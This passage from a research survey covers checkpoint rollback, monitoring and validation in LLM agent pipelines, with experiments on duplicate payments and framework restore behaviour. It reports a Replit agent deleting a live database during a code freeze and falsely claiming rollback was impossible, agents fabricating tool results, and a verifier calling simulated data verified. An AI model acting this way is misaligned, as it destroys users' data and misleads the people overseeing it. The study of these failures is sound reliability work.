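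The rule is hard to apply because models are poor at finding the first mistake in a long run. But rolling back to any checkpoint before the mistake will remove it, even if the system doesn't know the exact step, though it will have to redo some extra work.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) leaves the choice to the agent doing the work. The system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and its workspace, a folder of files, before each decision by the agent's model. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it can pick from a list of up to 80 checkpoints, each with a summary of what happened after it. The agent also writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which assumptions were wrong. AgentRewind restores the context and files to the same moment and adds the note. It reads the earlier steps from a log instead of running them again, so a message sent before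 the checkpoint is not sent twice.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that build on one another. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program checked the requirements in order and reported the first unmet one. A run failed after five submissions in a row failed the same requirement. The agents used one of four strategies after a rejection, and the table shows the average share of tasks completed over three runs.

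| Strategy | After a rejection | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent works on from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | The system resets everything but keeps a record of past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety review | As "Continue", but a small model vets every action in advance | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | The agent may return to a checkpoint of its choice | 87.8% | 51.2% |

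AgentRewind's advantage over restarting is statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.4 mini. The safety reviewer blocked any action it classified as unsafe, which cut GPT-5.4's success rate by almost half.

Zhuang and colleagues compared three strategies on a task in which an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then build a catalogue of image files, leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged. The library repair was the easier part under all three strategies. The agent that could only continue ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files, and it never recreated them exactly. The agent that restarted got the files back on each of 26 attempts but lost its library repair every time, and no attempt met all the requirements. The agent using AgentRewind made the same mistake, but it went back to just before the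 catalogue step and finished the task with its library repair intact.

Restoring only part of the state could be worse than not rolling back. When AgentRewind restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% when it continued without rolling back. After the partial rollback, the agent had no memory of changes that were still in its workspace. With only the files restored, it completed 65.9%.

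Restoring both without the note about the failed attempt gave 51.2%. The agents ran at temperature 0, so an agent returned to an identical context would tend to repeat its actions. Its mistakes would then mostly be solid faults, and the note gives it the new information it needs for a retry.

To test recovery more directly, Zhuang and colleagues resumed each of 50 failed runs from its final state, once with AgentRewind and once without. The agents rescued 15 runs with it and four without. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, where the agents solved 74 with AgentRewind, 70 by continuing and 63 by restarting.

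These experiments were favourable to rollback because a program detected every failure and correctly named an unmet requirement. Many of the validators in the previous section would have approved the faulty work, giving the agent no reason to go back. The experiments also used single agents. In a team, the system would have to restore the shared files and every agent that had used the faulty work.

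### Letting a reviewer choose

An agent that is on the wrong track may not realise it. Yu and colleagues' method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, which appeared in September 2026, therefore gives the decision to a separate reviewer. The agent can ask for a rollback and explain why, but it cannot order one. The reviewer also steps in on a schedule, every four to eight steps. After each review, it rates how urgently it should look again, from 0 to 1, and the next review follows after

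4 + 4 × (1 − urgency) steps.

If the reviewer decides to roll back, it writes a diagnosis, and a selector chooses a checkpoint in two stages. The selector first picks a short stretch of the run that probably contains the cause. It then compares summaries of the checkpoints in that stretch and chooses the latest one where restoring it would avoid the problem. The reviewer and the selector use the same underlying model as the agent.

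The system also limits what the agent remembers. It keeps the goal, facts about the environment, a history of what earlier attempts achieved and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out claims about the current state, because the rollback may have made them false. For example, after the system restores a draft without a hotel, the memory can record that an earlier attempt found a room near the station, but not that the traveller has a room.

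Yu and colleagues compared the method with five others on household tasks and science experiments in simulated text worlds, and on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and working with files. The table gives the average success rate over the three benchmarks.

| Method | How it recovers | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | No special mechanism | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
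| Self-Refine | Regular criticism, no restore | 34.2% | 55.7% | 71.5% |
| Reflexion | One restart with written lessons | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| LATS | Search over several possible paths | 37.6% | 53.3% | 67.3% |
| GA-Rollback | Restore on finding an unreliable step | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | Reviewer, two-stage selection and memory | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

Yu and colleagues' method had the best average with every model and came first in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion did slightly better. Rollback does not help by itself, since GA-Rollback scored 15 points below ReAct with DeepSeek-V3. On the science tasks, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, while Yu and colleagues' method did so about once.

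The choice of checkpoint mattered more for the stronger of the two models below. All the figures are success rates on the science tasks.

| Variant | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory but no rollback | 34.0% | 75.6% |
| Rollback but no memory for the agent | 35.4% | 74.2% |
| Always back to the start | 35.8% | 71.6% |
| Checkpoint chosen in one stage | 36.2% | 72.0% |
| Checkpoint chosen in two stages | 36.7% | 79.7% |

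With Qwen3.8-27B, rolling back to a badly chosen point was worse than not rolling back, but with Qwen3-14B the methods of choosing a point scored within one percentage point of each other. Removing the scheduled reviews and relying on the agent to request them reduced success to 34.3% and 73.4%, which supports having a separate reviewer watch for trouble. *AgentRewind* has no such reviewer, but nobody has compared the two systems on the same tasks.

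A wrong diagnosis can persist through every rollback. In one household task, an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, and because it could hold only one object, every later attempt to pick something up produced the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed the failures to the sink and the other objects. The first rollbacks therefore returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel, and the memory eventually listed the cloth as something the agent could not pick up. The fourth rollback went back far enough, but the agent immediately picked up the towel again. Six of the nine rollbacks in this run returned to the same checkpoint. The selector had a count of how often the system had already tried each checkpoint. A high count should have made the selector less likely to choose that checkpoint, but it treated the count as a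 reason to choose it again.

A rollback can also fix a problem that nobody has understood. In a science task, an agent in the wrong room failed to pick up a battery and blamed the wording of its command. The rollback happened to return it to the right room, where the same command worked. A written lesson, by contrast, can only pass on the reviewer's explanation.

### Checking without holding up the work

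Reviews take time, and in a long pipeline the delays add up. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) starts the next agent as soon as a monitored agent finishes, while a monitor checks the finished output. The monitor runs on a model with a different architecture from the agent's, which is meant to make the two less likely to miss the same errors. Developers can choose which agents to monitor, or let COCO run sample tasks to find the ones most likely to fail.

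The monitor reports whether there is an error, how confident it is, what kind of error it is and how to fix it. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, COCO restores the agent to its state before the step and runs it again. The new prompt includes the diagnosis, the instructions for the fix and the failed output as an example of what to avoid. Agents further down the pipeline then work from the corrected output. In one example, a pipeline turns product reviews into recommendations. The monitor detects that the second agent has left something out, and COCO reruns that agent.

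COCO allows only one correction per output, which rules out endless revision. But the algorithm does not check the corrected version, so a second mistake goes through.

Liang and colleagues tested COCO on arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, short programs and sentence writing. They report an average improvement of 6.5%. They also report that a small model with COCO reached 95.1% of the performance of a model 30 times its size, and that COCO closed 53.9% of the gap between the two. If the last two figures describe the same comparison, the remaining 4.9% is 46.1% of the original gap, which must have been about 10.6%. The small model would therefore have reached about 89% of the large model's performance without COCO, so COCO added only about six percentage points.

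The time saved also depends on how often the monitor rejects an output. Approval causes no delay, but after a rejection the system has to discard the work that later agents based on that output. Discarding work is acceptable in the benchmarks, where agents produce only text. In the trip example, though, the train agent could have bought a ticket before the monitor rejected the hotel dates, so a pipeline that checks in parallel still has to wait for the monitor's approval before each purchase.

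## What can a rollback not undo?

A rollback can restore the pipeline's own files and may be able to cancel a train ticket, but it cannot undo the effect of an email that the recipient has already read.

### Three targets of a rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It distinguishes three things a rollback may have to reverse.

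| Target | Example from the trip | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' own state | A wrong arrival date in the agents' notes | Copies may survive in summaries or in other agents' notes |
| A partly completed workflow | The flight and the hotel are booked, but the train is not | Every completed step needs a compensation that works |
| An external effect | A charge on the traveller's card | Someone else controls the record and may refuse to reverse it |

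Only 27 of the 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. The share was zero among works from before 2025 and 9.5% among those from 2026. Ding and colleagues say the count almost certainly overstates how many works can undo an external effect, because it combines all three targets. The collection also includes benchmarks and studies of failures, so the figure reflects what researchers have worked on rather than how many products have an undo function.

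### How a restore can repeat a payment

A restore that erases the record of a hotel booking can lead to a second booking, and payments carry the same risk. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how this can happen with a bank transfer:

1. The system saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent asks the bank to send $500 to Bob and gives the request a new reference number.
3. The bank makes the transfer.
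4. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a garbled reply and crashes.
5. The system restores the checkpoint, which contains no trace of the transfer.
6. The agent writes the request again, with a different reference number.
7. The bank has no record of that number, so it sends another $500.

Bob now has $1,000, and each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records.

Idempotency keys are a standard way for payment services to protect against repeated requests. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Payments are not idempotent, so the caller attaches a unique key to each intended payment, and the service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without moving any money.

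An idempotency key prevents duplicate actions when an ordinary program resends exactly the same request. An agent restored from a checkpoint writes its request again, and if it chose the key after that checkpoint, it has to choose another. Even at temperature 0, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the wording of the request.

The researchers tested this with the coding tool Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. A duplicate transfer occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without a restore. The researchers forced each restore at the worst moment, so the trials show that the fault can occur but not how often it does in practice.

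A restore can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. A simulated service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both attempts, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse. Someone able to trigger restores could exploit such faults, so preventing them matters for security as well as reliability.

### What agent frameworks do after a restore

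Zheng, Yang and colleagues also reviewed bug reports, forums and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, and found problems with repeated or leftover effects in all of them. Users reported that LangGraph reran tools when it resumed, CrewAI resent emails and n8n repeated charges. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session cannot undo external effects. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The researchers collected complaints but did not measure how often the problems occur, and some of the complaints, such as repeated tool calls in Vercel AI, may have nothing to do with restores.

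Effects can be repeated even when no language model is rewriting its requests. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks with ordinary programs in place of models and compared each framework's behaviour with its documentation.

| Framework | Documented behaviour | Behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | A restore does not rerun completed work | Completed steps ran again, along with their external effects |
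| LlamaIndex Workflows | Work before a pause may run again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | As documented |
| LangGraph | Completed tasks do not run again | True after a planned pause, but not after a sudden crash |

pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step, and AutoGen AgentChat was the only framework that rejected tampered state with a clear error. Moving a booking pipeline from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate bookings, even if the agents stay the same.

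Human approval did not prevent duplicates either. When several processes resumed the same paused run at the same time, one approval could let the action run several times. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process ran the action. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before anything runs, so only one can proceed.

### Five ways a restored run can go wrong

Even a faithful checkpoint restore can leave the agent in a situation that could not have arisen otherwise. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies five ways this happens, all of which can occur by accident.

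| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing state | An agent checks a settings file. After a crash, the system restores the note that the file passed but rebuilds the file from an old template. |
| Mixed moments | The agent's conversation records that the tests passed, but the restored files date from before the repair. |
| Changed surroundings | A restored mailing list still includes an employee who has since left. |
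| Different path | A random selection of tests finds a defect. After the restore, another selection misses it. |
| Forgotten effect | An agent obtains a new access key for a cloud service, and the restore erases the record. The agent requests another, leaving the first active with nobody keeping track of it. |

The researchers ran 347 tasks in each of five systems, with DeepSeek-v4 as the model, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run. The systems save different things. LangGraph and CrewAI save messages and progress but not files. Hermes and Cline save the workspace's files, and E2B saves the files and memory of an entire virtual machine. Their counts give these shares of runs with each fault:

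| Fault | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% | 67% |
| Mixed moments | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| Changed surroundings | 29% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% | 11% |
| Different path | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% | 68% |
| Forgotten effect | 5% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 2% |

Saving files closes some gaps in what a rollback can undo, but the files and the conversation will not match if the system restores them to different moments. Cline lets users restore either one alone, while Hermes restores old files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. E2B avoids both problems inside its virtual machine but has no control over what happens outside it.

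The percentages include any fault involving information or output that could change a task's result, so they do not show how many tasks failed. A restored agent that takes a different path may still finish correctly, and it may need a different path to avoid repeating a faulty plan. The systems also save checkpoints at different times, so Wu and colleagues caution against treating the table as a security ranking.

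Forgotten effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks involved outside services. To study them directly, the researchers built 96 workflows that each made a payment, sent a message or changed a resource. They tested saving the record before the action and after it, and interrupted each workflow between the two steps.

If the system acts before it saves a record, a crash between the two steps leaves the action unrecorded, and the agent may repeat it. If it saves first, the crash leaves a record of an action that never happened, and the agent skips it. Recovery failed in 90 of the 96 workflows when the system acted first and in 93 when it saved first. Changing the order only changes the kind of mistake, so the pipeline needs some help from the outside service.

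### Doing the task and recovering from a fault

An agent may fail after a fault because it recovers badly, or because it could not have done the task even without the fault. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by running every task in pairs from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. It calculates the recovery rate only over pairs in which the normal run succeeded.

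The main fault was a lost acknowledgement, in which the outside service makes the requested change but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent can't tell this apart from a request that never reached the service. If the request was a payment, the agent risks paying twice if it retries and not paying at all if it doesn't.

The main study tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks, in 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs, but when they could do the task, they recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. With a simple retry, 53% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate effect.

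The results depended heavily on the service. With a simple retry, agents never recovered on five tasks, because each repeated request created a duplicate. On three others, repeats did no harm and agents always recovered. Agents sometimes recovered on another three, and no normal run succeeded on the last task. A benchmark with a different mix of services could therefore give the same agents a very different average.

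Adding idempotency keys raised the recovery rate from 42.8% to 53.5% (95% interval for the gain, 0 to 24 percentage points). The gain was limited because only three of the 12 services recognised the keys. A program calculated each key from the task and the content of the request, so an identical request got the same key even after a restart. This solves the problem of the changing reference number as long as the agent does not reword the request, but it also causes two intended payments of the same amount to the same person to be treated as one.

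Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, succeeded in 79.2% of normal runs but recovered only 21.5% of the time with a simple retry. When all 12 services recognised the keys, the models recovered 97.2% of the time and produced no duplicates. Most of the remaining failures were empty or invalid model responses before the agent had called any tool. For lost acknowledgements, changing the services helped far more than using newer models.

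The right remedy also depends on when the fault occurs. On four tasks that allowed the comparison, the newer models had these recovery rates:

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Keys, where the service recognises them | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Query the service before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

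If nothing has changed yet, a simple retry works as well as any other approach. A half-finished change is the hardest case. Querying the service helped on only one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that a new version of a program was already in place and could direct traffic to it. In another, an interrupted Git command had left a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it.

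The sample has only 12 tasks, and repeating them thousands of times does not make them more representative. The researchers simulated the services and introduced only one fault per run. They added the query method after the main study, so its results are more exploratory.

### Holding, logging and querying

The simplest way to avoid having to undo an external effect is to delay it until the checks have passed. A travel pipeline can draft all five bookings, validate the whole itinerary and only then start buying. CoAgent, described earlier, similarly holds back payments until every earlier agent has finished. However, prices can rise and rooms can sell out while the pipeline waits. Delay also cannot prevent a crash during the purchase, a problem the remaining methods address.

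A log of external effects can stop a restored agent from repeating them, as long as the restore does not erase the log. Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose placing such a log between the agent and its tools. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the logged ones. It ignores details that normally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at what the agent is trying to do, such as how much it is paying and to whom. There are three possible outcomes:

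- If the request means the same as a logged one, the system returns the old response without acting again.
- If it differs, for example in the recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work.
- If it relies on a used approval, the system warns the agent before the call goes out.

In the bank example, the agent would receive the confirmation of the first transfer and move on. The researchers have not built or tested this system, and the comparing model could mistake an intended second payment for a repeat, or miss a repeat that the agent has phrased differently.

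The system also needs to log a request before sending it. If it waits for the bank's reply and that reply is lost, the log will have no record of the request. Mnemosyne, the system with the admission gate, therefore logs that it intends to send a payment before sending it. If the log shows an intention without a result after a crash, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the system should check with the bank before trying again.

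Some services give an agent no way to check whether its request took effect, as was the case in seven of the 12 *UndoBench* tasks. In those tasks, the query method did not resend the request, which was right every time because the fault always came after the change. In real use, if a payment request never reached the bank, not resending it would leave the bill unpaid. When neither the log nor the service shows whether a request took effect, a person has to investigate.

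### Irreversible steps and the Replit database

If an action cannot be reversed, controls have to apply before it happens. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying such actions before enabling a new version of an agent and applying stricter controls to them. For the trip, the pipeline could book refundable rooms by itself but ask the traveller before buying a non-cancellable ticket. The approval should cover one specific purchase, and the system should record its use in storage that a restore does not change.

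An instruction to the agent is a weak substitute for such a control. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out the agent during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system.

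Replit's agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's own documentation described rollback as covering database changes.

Much of the story comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases protect live data better than a freeze that the agent can ignore, because an agent without access to the data cannot delete it.

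If Lemkin had believed the agent's false claim that rollback was impossible, the loss could have become permanent. The opposite mistake would be just as dangerous, because an agent that wrongly classifies a deletion as reversible has less reason to avoid it. Pipelines should therefore rely on a tested recovery procedure, rather than the agent's judgement, to determine whether an action is reversible.

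### Checking a restore before it takes effect

A system can also check whether a restore is consistent with what has already happened outside the system. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact method for this. The method also covers forks, which split a run into alternative branches, and merges, which combine them.

In one example, an agent has to buy one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, chooses supplier R and authorises the payment. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L, and asks to merge that branch into the current work. A system that looked only at the restored files might request the same approval again, or buy from L even though it had already authorised payment to R.

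The checker therefore works from a record that the agent cannot alter. The record shows which results the task still requires, which actions the system has authorised, how far each call has progressed, and which calls refer to the same action. If a restored call is for approval of purchase 42, for example, the system must be able to match it to the approval it already has. The researchers prove that two records with identical calls and authorisations can require opposite decisions if they differ in which calls refer to the same action.

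The checker uses this record to list every way of finishing the task that obeys the rules. It then removes any that could leave a required result impossible to complete safely. The system may safely allow only those that remain. If none remain, the checker rejects the change and returns a proof that no safe way exists.

Two plans that are each safe can still fail this test when combined. Suppose a software team must keep two options open. For a normal release, the team gets approval before deploying. For an emergency release, it deploys first and files a report afterwards. Deploying immediately rules out the normal release, and waiting for approval rules out the emergency release. The checker rejects the combined plan because no first step keeps both options open.

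The researchers verified the finite version of the checker and its main safety property in the proof assistant Lean, and tested the program on tasks with up to 128 possible results. The guarantee depends on a complete record and on rules that cover everything that matters. Someone has to define the task's steps and required results in advance, which is easier for a purchase with fixed stages than for an open-ended research task. The checker cannot reverse the payment to supplier R. It can only keep the restored agent from acting as if the payment never happened.

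## Do validation and rollback together make pipelines more reliable, and at what cost?

Even a rollback that leaves no stray payments helps only if the next attempt goes better. Records of failed runs show where recovery fails, and a few developers have measured the effects of successful recovery.

### Ninety-five failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents research answers to questions, and seven came from the MAST collection. For each run, a fresh instance of Claude read the whole record and looked for the earliest error that led to the final failure. It then noted whether anything in the run contradicted the error, who noticed, and what they did.

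In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the wrong result typically appeared after a further 67% of the run. In 40 of the 95 runs, the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 25, an agent made something up, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed. In 10, a team's manager passed on a garbled or different task, so the agents never saw the real question.

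| What the records contain | Runs | Share of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the error before the failure | 68 | 72% |
| An agent acting on that evidence | 7 | 7% |
| An agent, tool or verifier flagging a deviation | 29 | 31% |
| A response, usually a new plan or a retry | 34 | 36% |
| A response that removed part of the error | 4 | 4% |
| A response that removed all of it | 0 | 0% |

Agents did not act on the evidence in 60 of the 68 runs that had it (88%). In 41 of these, the evidence was in the agents' input, but they never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned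 in another form.

The zero in the last row is partly a result of how the researchers chose their cases. The collections contain only failed runs, and a fault counted only if its consequences reached the failure, so an error that agents had fully repaired would not appear. In most of the 11 runs where Claude identified a later fault than the mistake human labellers had marked as decisive, the agents had repaired the earlier mistake. The study is therefore better evidence of how recovery fails than of how often it fails.

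Wang and colleagues also asked whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough. It would have been in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the other four, the error had reached shared state that a local restore does not cover. Most of the faults were therefore solid, meaning that they would recur on a retry. However, 35 is not an upper limit for methods such as AgentRewind, which add a note about the failed attempt.

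Detection looked more promising. Claude judged that an independent validator reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 64, and rechecking beliefs against the outside world in 41. Checkpointing could have caught it in only one run, presumably because a checkpoint does not detect errors.

These are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The researchers also have no measure of how well Claude's annotations agree with human ones. The fault Claude chose was within one step of the human-labelled mistake in 59% of the Who&When runs, although "fault" and "mistake" are defined differently. No run damaged an outside system, so the study provides no evidence about failed cancellations or refunds.

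Without relying on the annotations, a text search of the full Who&When collection showed that a content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of 58 runs by the Magentic-One system. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A pipeline that checks each agent's output but not the final answer would miss this failure.

### Rolling back with a diagnosis

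In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested the full sequence of checking, rolling back and retrying. Agents built on small models used simulated tools and had to report a total. Ordinary code recomputed the total from the tool results the agent had received and checked that the agent had made every required call. The reported figures imply that 63 of 120 runs were correct and that the code flagged 55 of the 57 wrong ones. It flagged none of the correct ones.

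The system returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, then resumed it with one of several messages. A separate scoring program checked whether the new answer was right.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Wrong runs recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% | 14.7 |
| An instruction to check again | 36% | 5.8 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
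| The finding, with its values | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Naming the failed check raised the share of correct runs from 52% to 73% and added about one model call per run. A plain retry, which rolls back without adding new information, would have reached about 60%, so the message contributed more than the second attempt. After correction for testing several messages, only the message naming the failed check clearly beat the plain retry. Including the values did not help further, even though 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total.

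The task suited this method unusually well because code could calculate the answer from the agent's own records. Dubey also designed the checks after inspecting failures from the first batch of runs, which appears to be the batch in the table. On 120 new tasks, the unchanged checks still caught 93% of wrong runs and flagged none of the 64 correct ones. A language model validator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did less well on a different set of runs, detecting 55% of failures and flagging 5% of healthy runs.

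A retry also cannot repair a broken tool. Dubey injected five kinds of fault into 25 live runs, and the only agents that recovered were those that had drifted from their goal, in four of five cases. When a tool was broken, the new attempt got the same bad result. The intervention still reduced wasted steps by stopping looping agents after 10 steps instead of 30.

### The team of rivals

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial financial analysis system built by their company, Isotopes AI. The user first approves a plan and the criteria for success. Workers then write code and produce charts, and critics running on other companies' models approve or reject the results. Rejected work goes back to the same team without a new plan.

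The company examined 522 customer sessions. In 130, the work passed without a critic intervening. Critics intervened in the other 392, and users accepted the result in 351 of those and rejected it in 41.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues say that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. Their figure of 92.1% is the share of all sessions that users did not reject, including the 130 that needed no correction. The share is 89.5% among sessions with an intervention. That figure is accurate only if every intervention addressed a real error and users noticed every error that remained. The company did not measure false rejections. If a critic rejected sound work and then approved the next version, the session would count as an intercepted error.

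The customer sessions had no comparison system, and the only comparison used one task, matching nine invoices against an expense report. The team of agents found the correct discrepancy in 18 of 20 trials, and a single agent found it in 6 of 10. With so few trials, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven if the two were equally accurate. In five further trials, the researchers told the single agent to verify an answer that was already correct, and it switched to a wrong one in three of them.

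In the 392 sessions with an intervention, repeated attempts used 38.6% of the credits charged to customers and 21.8% of the processing time. They therefore added 63% to the credits and 28% to the time used by first attempts alone. The 109 sessions with six or more repeated attempts accounted for 68% of the spending on repeated attempts.

In both cases, the people who built the system also tested it, but their results fit those of the AgentRewind experiments, in which rollback also worked well when a program detected the failures. Results with less dependable checks are mixed. In TeamBench, for instance, one model's teams scored higher without a validator.

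A check can also be too strict for the worker that depends on it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes a verifier that fetched each search result twice and withheld it if the two versions differed too much. With 30% of results corrupted, it blocked every corrupted result from reaching a Qwen agent but accepted only about half of all results. At three levels of corruption, verification raised the Qwen agent's scores by 0.5 to 5.9 points and lowered a Llama agent's by 1.7 to 4.8 points.

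### Knowing who is at fault

Dubey's agents did better when they knew which check had failed, but knowing which agent has failed may be less useful. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied teams that had no rollback and had to recover while working. Four agents built on GPT-5.4 mini had three minutes to make as many soups as possible in a simulated kitchen, and could talk by chat. In three quarters of the 720 episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time.

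| What the faulty agent did | Teammates named it | Named it and described the problem in one message | Average soups, ordinary → stronger monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised one thing and did another | 90% | 61% | 6.7 → 6.5 |
| Took over other agents' jobs | 88% | 54% | 5.0 → 6.5 |
| Left ingredients in inconvenient places | 97% | 31% | 2.7 → 4.8 |
| (No faulty agent) | | | 8.0 → 5.0 |

Teams most often named the faulty agent when it misplaced ingredients, but this was also the fault they recovered from least. In 64 of 90 episodes, they repeated the same request to the agent without adding anything about the state of the kitchen. Output after detection rose most clearly when the faulty agent broke its promises, which was also when messages were most likely to both name the agent and describe the problem.

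Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on having both in the same message. They base this on comparing three kinds of fault that also differ in other ways. A broken promise may be easier both to describe and to work around. The faulty agent could not change its behaviour, so its teammates could recover only by reorganising their own work. Another pipeline might also be able to replace the faulty agent.

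The last column is more directly relevant to validators. Under stronger monitoring, agents had to identify who was causing a breakdown and tell that agent what to do. This helped against two of the three faults, but it cut the output of healthy teams by 37.5% because agents treated ordinary delays as failures and interrupted each other. Judging by these averages, stronger monitoring would increase output overall only if the agent that misplaces ingredients were present in nearly 60% of episodes.

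### Corrections that arrive too late

A correct diagnosis can still do harm if it describes a situation that has since changed. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyses this problem with a mathematical model. Reduced to one number that the agents are trying to get right, the model is

error in the next round = error now − *b* × error τ rounds ago

Here, τ is the delay before a correction arrives, and *b* is its strength. With *b* = 1, each correction subtracts the whole of the error that the validator saw. The errors die out only if

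0 < *b* < 2 sin(π / (4τ + 2))

At or above the upper limit they do not die out, and beyond it they swing ever more widely.

| Delay in rounds | Strength must stay below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.445 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

Suppose the agents' estimate of the trip's cost has been $800 too high for several rounds. Corrections then begin, each subtracting the full error from two rounds earlier. The first brings the error to zero. The next two are also based on the old $800 error, so they take it to −$800 and then −$1,600. Later corrections push it back up past zero, and it reaches +$2,400 after seven rounds. If each correction subtracts only half the earlier error, the error swings to −$600, then to +$450, and gradually disappears.

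In the full model, agents also move towards each other's views. If their messages are delayed as long as the corrections, the limit applies to the combined strength of both influences. If their messages arrive immediately, the limit on corrections alone is at least as high as in the table, provided the agents do not overshoot when they move towards each other.

Itkin first tested the threshold in a simulation that limited the effect of large corrections. For delays of one, two and three rounds, the swings began at the first tested strength above the predicted limit. The next test used six language models and eight questions with numerical answers. A program calculated a half-strength correction, and the agents were told to follow it. In five of the six models, answers varied more with a delay of five rounds than with none. Because a program imposed the corrections, this result does not establish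 that ordinary validators produce the same pattern.

In a third test, which used 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier, the agents declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether the longer delay made errors fluctuate more or less. The original June version, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), claimed that experiments confirmed the oscillations and that checking answers against evidence eliminated them. The September revision makes neither claim and corrects a mistake in how the programs counted the delay.

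The mathematics still shows a risk for pipelines that let work continue during a check, as COCO does. If the budget agent has already cut $800 from the itinerary, a late message that the plan is $800 over budget could lead it to cut another $800. The pipeline can prevent this by recording which version each verdict refers to and ignoring verdicts on versions that agents have since replaced.

### A break-even rule

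Whether validation and rollback are worth their cost depends on how much damage a wrong result does. The calculation needs these quantities:

- *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong before the check
- *d*, the share of wrong outputs that the validator rejects
- *f*, the share of correct outputs that it rejects
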